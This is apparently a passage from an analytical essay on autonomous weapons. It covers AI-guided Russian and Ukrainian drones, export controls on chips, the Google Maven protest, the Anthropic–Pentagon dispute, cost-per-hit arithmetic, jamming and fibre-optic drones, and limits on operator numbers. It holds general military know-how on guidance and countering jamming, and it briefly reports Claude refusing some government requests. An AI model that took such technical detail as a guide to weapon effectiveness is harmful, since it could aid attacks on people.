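The V2U, which Russia has used in combat since February 2025, is the strongest of these cases. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said that it can search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). CSIS considers it "likely" that Russia has fielded a fully autonomous system, partly because the V2Us that Ukrainian specialists examined lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Yet Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a two-way mobile data link among the drone's features, and UNITED24 Media reported that operators can take manual control through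 a Ukrainian SIM card. Russia may have built different versions, or one version may be able to fly both autonomously and under manual control, like the sentry gun whose operator can switch it to automatic.

Reports also conflict over the MS001, an upgraded version of the long-range Shahed drone. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, as saying that it "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". But an analyst in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* described a Shahed with the same Jetson computer as having machine vision only for terminal guidance. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said only that the Jetson in the S-71M "may indicate" the use of AI.

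### Is better civilian AI enough by itself?

Autonomous weapons took years to appear after their parts went on sale, which suggests that civilian progress alone was not enough to produce them. In 2023 Nvidia released the version of the Jetson Orin used in the S-71M, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Russia and Ukraine had been working on drones with machine vision since at least the middle of that year, but in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, still titled its assessment *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Russia began testing AI-guided versions of the Molniya, the type of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, only in May 2026. Until then, Meduza notes, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to hold a target that an operator had already chosen.

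Access to parts does not guarantee a working autonomous weapon, as the drone maker Kronshtadt illustrates. In 2021 the company presented plans for a large drone that would lead a swarm of up to ten small ones. Two years later it was looking to another manufacturer for the swarm software, and CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined the company's Orion drone found plenty of commercial American components, but not the computing power that recognition software would normally need on board. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

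By contrast, civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya in garages. It was made mostly of foam and plywood, and it reached the front by May 2024. Once soldiers had found it useful, the government paid for mass production. Russia therefore had large numbers of a cheap drone, and regular feedback from its pilots, before adding AI targeting. Beskrestnov thinks the new version is so dangerous because Russia has put AI on its cheapest drone along the entire front.

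ZALA's software shows how little separates civilian and military uses. The company sells a system called IRRA that runs on board its civilian drones and looks for faults in energy installations, hot spots in fires and the edges of floods. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an aid called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the last part of an attack, and CSIS infers that the two are the same software. As far as outsiders can tell, though, the Lancet's operators still choose its targets. The same recognition software can therefore serve a civilian inspector, a weapon under human control or an autonomous weapon, depending on what its users allow it to do.

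Ukraine has access to the same commercial parts but has made partly different choices. Beskrestnov said its neural network specialists mostly work on finding hidden enemy positions in reconnaissance pictures, although it also has prototypes of AI-guided drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. This restraint may not last. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

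Ackerman was therefore right that civilian industry would make these weapons feasible and that no one would stop it. But between the sale of a Jetson and the strike at Zaporizhzhia, people had to gather combat pictures, fund production, test the drones over an inhabited city and decide to leave out the antenna. Governments can still refuse those steps.

Armies are also adopting another kind of civilian AI, the large language models behind chatbots. Some are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model and anyone can download and modify it. According to CSIS, Russia builds software for its government and armed forces on American, French and Chinese open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. So far this software seems to have little to do with its drones. Commbox's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a copy of another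 CSIS report, reports that the Russian military itself rates its image and sound processing at 6 to 9 on a readiness scale from 1 to 9, and its language processing at 1 to 3, which is still experimental.

### Can suppliers withhold the hardware?

Russia depends heavily on foreign electronics for its unmanned systems. CSIS counted 705 components relevant to AI in these systems and traced 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory to companies headquartered in the United States. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the components. In principle, this gives American suppliers and their government some leverage.

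In practice, suppliers have found it hard to withhold their technology. Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022, but the Jetson in the S-71M dates from March 2025, according to markings that Ukrainian intelligence published. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the likely routes through China and Hong Kong, which American officials regard as major transit points for restricted technology. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The figure of 9 percent is based on where manufacturers have their headquarters, so it leaves out American chips that arrive through Chinese resellers. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the module to students, developers and startups, that many resellers offer used ones, and that it cannot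 track products after it has sold them.

American export controls also have a gap. They cover the processors used to train large models in data centres, but Tom's Hardware reports that they do not cover small modules like the Jetson Orin. The United States does restrict exports to Russia for military use, so selling a module directly to a Russian drone factory would be illegal, but selling it to a robotics company in Shenzhen might be legal, and it could then be resold several times.

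The quantities are also small by the standards of the chip trade. Fitting 100,000 drones a year with the cheapest Jetson would take about $25 million worth of them at list price. Smugglers can hide an amount that small more easily than a shipment of data centre processors worth billions. Molniya's designers chose common commercial parts partly because governments find them hard to restrict.

Tighter controls could still help. Russia goes to the trouble of importing American modules despite having Chinese suppliers next door, which suggests that the alternatives are worse or would take time to adopt. If Nvidia and its distributors had to record who bought each module, investigators could trace captured ones to the reseller by their markings. That would raise Russia's costs and might delay a new weapon model by some months, but it probably wouldn't end production, because the designers could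 adapt their software to another small computer.

### Can suppliers withhold the models?

Google employees made the first serious attempt to withhold commercial AI from weapons. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video, and Google was one of its contractors. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

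The protest changed Google's conduct for some years, but other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir, carried on Maven. The Pentagon also kept access to TensorFlow, the machine learning software Google said it had been helping with, because Google had already released it for anyone to use. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge on weapons, Google removed it from its principles. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

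The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder test, because this time the company's leadership refused and the government fought back. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, so its objection to fully autonomous weapons could lapse if the models improve.

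Negotiations failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk". The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the rest of the federal government can still buy Claude.

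The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a pro-Pentagon account from the conservative outlet PJ Media, explains the difference. One of the laws mainly covers adversaries who might sabotage a system. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled the designation under this law unlawful. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

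The other law covers any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of danger this law addresses. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

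The appeals court did not order Anthropic to supply anything, so an American company can still refuse. But the ruling allows the Pentagon to treat a company's openly stated limit on use as a security risk, and also to keep that company's products out of other firms' defence work. Large Pentagon suppliers will hesitate to ask for a similar limit.

Rival firms accepted the Pentagon's main demand, that it be allowed to use their models for all lawful purposes. xAI reportedly agreed in the same month. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, and published part of the text. It adds that the Pentagon will not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon can weaken this limit itself, because it writes department policy. If the rewrite of the 2023 directive requires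 less human control, OpenAI's limit will weaken too, without any change to the contract.

Refusal has some effect with large models, because only a few companies can build the best ones, they can train a model to decline certain tasks, and the customer depends on them for new versions. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents. The Pentagon probably would not have fought this dispute in two courts if the company's limits had made no practical difference. However, refusal by one company mainly affects which company's model the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon would lose access to the best models only if all the leading developers refused together, and even then it could use somewhat weaker open-weight models, as Russia already does.

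AI companies could not have prevented the strike at Zaporizhzhia by refusing to supply their models. Claude and its rivals run in data centres, which a drone without an antenna cannot reach, and a Jetson has far too little memory to hold a model of that size. The drone probably carried a small recognition model, which a competent team can train itself and copy onto as many drones as it has. Large models could matter more for other kinds of autonomous weapon, for example by assigning targets to hundreds of drones at once. The few companies that make the best models may be able to delay those weapons significantly. The cheap drones that attack whatever matches a picture have no such supplier. Nvidia comes closest, but it had stopped selling to Russia four years before the strike.

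## What autonomous weapons cost to build and to use well

The 2015 letter predicted that autonomous weapons would spread everywhere because they would be cheap. It was largely right about the hardware, and software is cheap to copy. But an army also has to pay for warheads, pilots, pictures of targets, tests and replacement drones, and it has to learn to use all of these together. These costs vary far more between users than the price of a drone does.

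### The price of a drone

The most useful public prices come from Ukraine and are mostly for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the onboard camera. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module for them, the TFL-1, which steers the drone over the last few hundred metres to its target. The module has a camera, a distance sensor and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with hobbyists, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The company sells an FPV drone with the module for 20,500 hryvnias (about $480), which can carry up to 4 kilograms and fly up to 30 kilometres. Another manufacturer, Vyriy, charges 18,500 hryvnias (about $450) for a drone with the same module, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

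Reported prices for the module differ. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts it at $100. The company says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) that its products add 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, which would be roughly $40 to $75 for Vyriy's. Either way, guidance costs less than good night vision. According to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, The Fourth Law's night version, which has a thermal camera, sells for 48,000 hryvnias, more than twice the price of the daytime version.

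None of these drones is an autonomous weapon. DroneXL (2026) stressed this about a newer drone with The Fourth Law's guidance: a person still finds the target and commits to the strike. A drone that picked its own targets might need a better computer, but most of the extra cost would be in training data, software and testing. An army pays these costs once per design. If they came to $5 million, they would add $5,000 to the cost of each drone if the army built 1,000, but only $50 if it built 100,000. Autonomy therefore costs a small buyer much more per drone than it costs a country that makes drones in huge numbers, unless the small buyer can get a copy of somebody else's finished program.

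Testing is the easiest of these costs to underestimate. An army that wants to be 95 percent sure that a drone attacks the wrong thing on fewer than one flight in 100 needs about 300 test flights in a row without a mistake, because a drone that erred on 1 percent of flights would still have a 5 percent chance of completing all 300 without one. The army would have to repeat the tests after every important change to the software. By comparison, at an American competition for cheap attack drones in August 2026, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 designs, or about 80 per design (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

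### What a hit costs

For an army that uses up its drones, the cost per hit matters more than the cost per drone. If a drone costs c and hits its target with probability p0, each hit takes 1/p0 drones on average and costs c/p0. A guidance module that costs m per drone and raises the probability to p1 changes the cost per hit to (c + m)/p1. The module lowers the cost per hit if m is less than c(p1/p0 − 1).

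In an invented example, a $500 drone hits its target 20 percent of the time, and a $300 module raises that to 50 percent. The module reduces the cost per hit from $2,500 to $1,600, and would reduce it at any price below $750.

Real hit rates are harder to find. Defence Matters reports The Fourth Law's claim that its module produces two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more money, and notes that nobody has published independent test data. If the claim is true, the cost per hit falls by between 45 and just over 70 percent. Ukraine's Arms Monitor puts the hit rate in combat at around 80 percent, without saying who measured it. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches in early trials all hit. That is limited evidence of the hit rate in combat, because a drone that hits only 74 percent of the time would hit ten out of ten in about one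 in twenty such trials, and trials are usually easier than combat.

The company has an obvious interest in these numbers, but the module would still pay for itself even if they were badly inflated. If the drone alone costs $350 and the module $100, the hit rate needs to rise by only 29 percent, for example from 20 percent to 26 percent. The case for guidance is stronger for long-range attack drones, which generally cost tens of thousands of dollars. A $300 module on a $30,000 drone pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by 1 percent, for example from 20 percent to 20.2 percent.

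The formula leaves out the cost of the crew. If each flight also costs $500 in soldiers' time and risk, the most the army in the first example should pay for a module doubles to $1,500. The saving would be larger if the drones needed no pilots. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones in the air currently need about 10,000 people to fly them, whereas one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous drones. He acknowledged that people would still have to make, transport and maintain them.

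So far I have assumed that a person picks the target. When the software picks it, the army also has to consider attacks on the wrong targets. Suppose that 1 percent of flights end in such an attack, and that the army would pay $50,000 to avoid each one. This adds $500 to the cost of every flight and raises the cost per hit from $1,600 to $2,600, slightly more than with no module. An army that does not care about mistakes still pays $1,600 per hit and can also skip most of the testing, so by this reasoning autonomous weapons are cheapest for the users whom the 2015 signatories feared most.

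### From a cheap drone to a working force

Well before the war in Ukraine, political scientists questioned whether cheap drones would spread easily. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2016 that a state must first be able to produce effective drones and then provide the organisation and infrastructure to use them, and that both are harder than people assume. Michael Horowitz had argued more generally in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that how widely a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. An innovation that almost everyone can afford can therefore still spread slowly if it requires extensive reorganisation.

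Scharre also considers adoption by militaries the biggest barrier to highly automated war, which he expects to be decades away. One of his examples is how soldiers see their jobs. The US Air Force calls the people who fly its drones pilots and seats them in a kind of cockpit, in flight suits. The Army has no such attachment to pilots and flies nearly the same aircraft with enlisted "operators". It was quicker to automate take-off and landing and more willing to let one person control several aircraft.

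The Pentagon's attempts to buy drones in bulk are a good test of these arguments because it has plenty of money. In August 2023 it started a programme called Replicator, which aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to counter China. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds, according to a Congressional Research Service review cited by WTMA (2025). The exact number is classified. The programme's former director took a more favourable view, saying that the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*).

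According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Responsible Statecraft, the delay arose because some of the systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and some were only a concept when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones. The software problem matters most for cost, because much of the saving from autonomy comes from letting a few people control many weapons. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Defense One, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, 2026).

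Its other programme, Drone Dominance, started in December 2025 and has a simpler aim, which is to buy small one-way attack drones. It buys them in four rounds, and companies compete for the orders in tests called Gauntlets. The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, with the price per drone falling from $5,000 to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By June 2026 the target had shrunk to more than 200,000 drones at about $3,000 each, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). The second round was supposed to be worth $300 million, according to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*. The Pentagon plans to order 60,000 drones in that round, which is still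 $5,000 each, although officials describe them as cheaper than those of the first round.

The Pentagon has been paying about ten times the Ukrainian price. The drones are not identical, but much of the difference probably comes from an American law that bars the military from using Chinese components. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) attributes the late deliveries to a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, sensors and chips. By August 25, when the companies should have finished, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker.

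The early drones also performed poorly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent managed to fly 10 kilometres. Failed flights raise the cost of each hit. If a $5,000 drone arrives 24 percent of the time and then hits 80 percent of the time, each hit costs about $26,000. If it always arrived, each hit would cost $6,250. Officials said that in the second Gauntlet, all 11 designs that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. That is a big improvement in six months, though some individual drones of those designs may have fallen short.

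Designs also go out of date quickly. The company that won the first Gauntlet by about 12 points came fourth in the long-distance part of the second, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. An army that buys a large stock may therefore have to replace it before using it.

Buying drones is only part of what the Pentagon expects to spend on them. Its 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for drones and related systems, of which $16.9 billion would go to buying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Another $14.4 billion is for defending against drones, and most of the rest is for logistics, coordination between systems, and personnel. The Army is also creating specialist jobs in drones and robotics, so that soldiers who learn these skills can keep using them and teach others. The Senate Appropriations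 Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military was slow to bring lessons from recent wars into training and doctrine, and wrote that progress would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

This evidence only partly supports Horowitz and the Gillis. Many of the American problems come from a peacetime bureaucracy and a rule against Chinese parts. Ukraine and Russia have no such rule, and the war forces them to learn quickly. They now build millions of FPV drones a year. Difficulty adopting a weapon can delay its spread by years, but a war can greatly shorten that delay.

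These totals are also limited evidence about autonomy. The Department of War describes the drones it is buying as "artificial intelligence-enabled", but the best performer in the close-quarters test, the Archer from Neros, flies itself to an "operator-selected target", according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). This is terminal guidance, since a person still chooses the target. The factories, crews and supply lines behind such drones would still make it much quicker to field autonomous ones later.

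### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

The best-known argument about cheap autonomous weapons began with *Slaughterbots*, a film that Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. It shows palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill people with a small explosive charge to the head. A fictional arms executive says $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones to murder politicians and students.

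Scharre replied the next month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), calling the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there is no effective defence, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought that even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He also doubted that a ban would help, since terrorists could build crude versions anyway.

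Russell and three colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, answered in January 2018. Their main argument, as bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces it, was that autonomous weapons are potential weapons of mass destruction because they need no individual supervision, so a few people could launch an essentially unlimited number of them. On mass production, they pointed to the Switchblade, a small American anti-personnel drone already in production. But a human operator guides the Switchblade, so it proved only that governments would mass-produce small killing drones, not that they would remove the operators.

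Evidence since then supports Russell on production. One Ukrainian manufacturer claims to deliver up to 350,000 drones a month. Even if this is exaggerated, small attack drones are now among the most numerous guided weapons ever made. But most still have their own pilot, so the scaling he described has not yet happened.

The film's drones would also have to be much cheaper than today's. The film's $25 million would buy about 52,000 of The Fourth Law's $480 drones, or 5,000 at the Pentagon's price. Russell seems to have had toys in mind. He told Zeta Alpha, a company blog, that he had once bought his children radio-controlled quadcopters one inch across for about $2.50 each. In his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he imagined a shipping container holding a million small lethal drones, each with three grams of explosive. A forty-foot container holds roughly 67 cubic metres, which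 leaves each drone a space about four centimetres on a side. A drone that small can carry very little battery, so someone would have to bring the container close to the victims. A Swiss government test on a model head in 2018 suggested that three grams of explosive can kill at close range, but the $2.50 toy has no explosive and no computer able to find a person. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a weapon of the toy's size and price that can find and kill someone.

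Both sides have been partly right about defences. Scharre was right that armies would develop defences against small drones, and some of these are themselves cheap drones that ram or blow up other drones. But they have not made small drones ineffective, and in his later interview Scharre called the drones in Ukraine "kind of hard to defend against". The security researcher Nicholas Weaver argued on the website Lawfare that protecting civilians is an especially difficult research problem. He pointed out that police cannot carry secret military equipment around a city in the back of their cars. Soldiers at the front know they are targets and can put up nets, but nets can't protect a whole city.

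Russell wrote that a weapon which works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army because it could always send three drones. If the drones fail independently, at least one succeeds 99.2 percent of the time. But a net or a jammer that stops one drone is likely to stop the other two as well, so sending three helps less against such defences than this calculation implies.

The film's scenario has therefore become more plausible since 2017, but it has not happened. Scharre was too quick to dismiss mass production. Russell's weapon of mass destruction would still require either drones far smaller and cheaper than the ones armies use, or a much larger attack with autonomous weapons than anyone has attempted.

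### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups already use drones heavily, but a person almost always pilots them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 the following year and 233 the year after that. In just the first six months of 2023 they carried out 260. Owen West, who runs Drone Dominance, told DefenseScoop (2026) that cheap drones caused a "staggering proportion" of casualties in Colombia and several other countries. He has a drone programme to defend and gave no numbers, but the trend in Mexico is hard to dispute.

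The cartels' success depends on skilled people. Ukrainian investigators have reportedly looked into whether men linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones, though the attacks in Mexico had multiplied long before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues argue that armed groups learn things in wars that they cannot get from open-source AI, such as how to avoid countermeasures and fit drones into their existing tactics. They conclude that what has spread so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge".

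The most prominent claim about autonomous weapons in a civil war concerns Libya. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargu-2 drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters there in 2020. He takes the attacks to have been autonomous, but those words would also fit remotely piloted drones. A manufacturer linked to the Turkish government built the Kargu-2, and the drones reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo. An armed group could similarly get a finished autonomous weapon from a state that supports it, or capture one, rather than build its own.

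Scharre expects cheap drones and easily copied software to benefit weaker actors more than strong ones. He is probably right about drones in general. Ukraine badly weakened Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive drone boats that cost a small fraction of the price of the ships they sank or damaged. But autonomy may be less useful to a cartel than to an army. A cartel that carries out a few attacks a week needs only a few pilots, and a pilot can find a particular rival's house much more reliably than a home-made recognition program. Autonomy becomes more useful as a group launches more drones at once, or when its enemy jams the radio link. A cartel that faced heavy police jamming would have more reason to let its drones finish the attack by themselves, and could probably buy the means for about $100.

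## Battlefield pressures that remove the human link

Armies in Ukraine already face heavy jamming every day, are short of trained pilots, and have to shoot down some targets that arrive very fast. All three pressures give an army reasons to hand work to software, and these reasons matter more as drones take over the fighting. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports an estimate by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, that drones now make 95 percent of battlefield strikes. But an army can automate the steering of a drone, or even its search, and still have a person choose what it attacks.

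### Jamming

The pilot of a radio-controlled drone sends it commands and watches the video it sends back. A jammer drowns out the commands with noise on the same frequencies. Defenders usually put jammers close to whatever they want to protect, so an attacking drone gets closer to the jammer as it flies away from its pilot.

The strength of a radio signal falls roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful and 10 kilometres apart. Halfway between them, the drone receives both equally well. One kilometre from the jammer, the noise is 81 times as strong as the pilot's signal, and at 100 metres it is almost 10,000 times as strong. Radios that hop between frequencies can tolerate some noise, but there is a limit. The drone also has to descend to hit a target, and hills, trees or buildings may then block the signal even if nobody is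 jamming it.

Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot flies until the target appears in the video and marks it. The software then finds the same object in each new picture and steers towards it. According to Breaking Defense (2025), it covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes between 4 and 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The Gaze quotes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have reached it without such guidance.

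Target lock helps against jamming only if the pilot can lock on before the link fails. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard explained in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that reliable locking requires the target to fill enough pixels. If jamming starts five kilometres out and the camera can lock on only from one kilometre, the drone has to cover four kilometres with no pilot and no locked target.

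To attack a fuel depot despite jamming, a person can mark the exact building on a photograph before launch and let the drone navigate there by map matching. If the target is a vehicle that has moved since the last photograph and no link survives, only the software can pick it out. Jamming therefore creates a need for autonomous target selection mainly when the target moves, the jamming reaches far beyond it, and the army has no other way to keep a pilot connected.

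### Drones on a cable

Fibre-optic cable is the most important other way to protect a drone from jamming. The drone unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Hills and trees don't block the signal either, so the drone does not have to climb to stay in contact. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, Russia first used such drones in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian supply lines in its Kursk region. Ukraine copied them.

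Adevărul's *Rușii au introdus în luptă drone cu fibră optică* reported in November 2025 that most fibre-optic drones fly between 10 and 25 kilometres. That month, Fedorov confirmed that Russia also had a 50-kilometre version, which he said was heavy, slow, sensitive to wind and hampered by obstacles. A military analyst quoted in 24 Kanal's *Вони дуже маленькі* reported seeing Ukrainian officers claim a range of 65 kilometres for some Russian models.

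Estimates of the share of drones that use cable depend on which drones are counted. An official in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) put it at no more than 15 percent of drones along the whole front in January 2026, with large differences between sectors. Cable drones made up almost a third of the first 100,000 FPV drones that Ukrainian units chose through a new ordering system, according to *First 100,000 FPV drones delivered to troops via DOT-Chain Defence*. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that the share in Ukraine's National Guard has risen from about a fifth to 70 percent. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its figure doesn't represent the whole front, but it shows how far a force can shift to cable drones if it chooses to.

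Supply has grown quickly too. Ukraine's defence ministry received 374,000 cable drones under its state contracts in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. By April 2026, that year's deliveries had already reached more than 92 percent of the 2025 total, Censor.NET reported in *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026).

The main threat to this alternative is now its price. The cost of suitable fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre in 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* attributes the rise partly to new AI data centres, which need the same fibre. It adds that Ukrainian drones struck Russia's only fibre plant in 2025, which made Russia more dependent on Chinese supplies as well.

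Twenty kilometres of optical fibre used to cost $80, slightly less than a $100 terminal guidance module. It now costs $600, more than an entire radio-controlled FPV drone, which the Kyiv Independent says can cost as little as $350. The higher price of fibre is now a reason to rely on guidance software instead.

An army can still choose to pay the higher price for fibre. If Ukraine used a million cable drones a year, each with 20 kilometres of fibre, the increase of $26 a kilometre would cost it about $520 million a year. That is a lot of money for Ukraine, but its allies could help pay. Some manufacturers are instead fitting drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300 and also keep a person connected.

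Cable-guided drones considerably weaken the claim that jamming makes autonomous weapons necessary, at least within about 25 kilometres. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's cable drones had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. Fedorov expects countermeasures against cable drones to push both armies towards autonomous drones anyway. He may be right, but one of the most common countermeasures is a net across the road, which would also stop an autonomous drone. Beyond about 50 kilometres, cable is little help, and an army that wants to hunt moving vehicles there needs a satellite link, a chain of radio relays or software that chooses targets.

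### Too few operators

Ukraine is running short of soldiers, and Russia has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. Terminal guidance eases the shortage of skilled pilots, because even a tired or badly trained pilot can hit a target once the software has locked on. But each drone still needs a pilot for the rest of its flight, so to use fewer pilots, an army has to automate the flight out and the search as well.

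Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes and needs a person for two of them, to look at a possible target and decide whether to attack it. One person could then handle at most ten drones. In general, the limit is T/a, where T is the length of the flight and a is the time a person must spend on each drone.

The practical limit is lower, because drones do not find targets one at a time. If ten drones each need attention a tenth of the time, at random moments, then whenever one needs it there is a 61 percent chance (1 − 0.9^9) that at least one other does too. With five drones the chance is 34 percent, and with three it is 19 percent. A drone can wait if it is circling above a parked truck, but it may lose a moving truck while it waits.

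One person could plausibly approve every attack by three to ten drones, depending on the target. With the swarm of 100 that Paul Scharre described, that person could give each drone only 12 seconds of attention in a 20-minute flight. At such ratios, the army has to let the software choose targets or accept approvals that may mean very little.

There is little evidence that anyone has reached high ratios of drones to operators in combat. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 attack drone advertises that 20 of them can work together, according to The Independent. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, is still building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need people only at the last step, Small Wars Journal reports. Neither system comes with a figure for how many people would run it. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, told Euromaidan Press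 that autonomy would let one operator strike several targets at once, but he was describing a future advantage.

The software is also not yet good enough at searching for targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. Merlin Hipp, whose German company supplies Ukraine, said his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. But that figure seems to measure the model's confidence in its identifications rather than the share of targets it finds.

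Russia has responded to the demand for operators mainly by recruiting more people. According to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Forces News (2026), Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units at the start of the year and planned to have 165,000 by the end.

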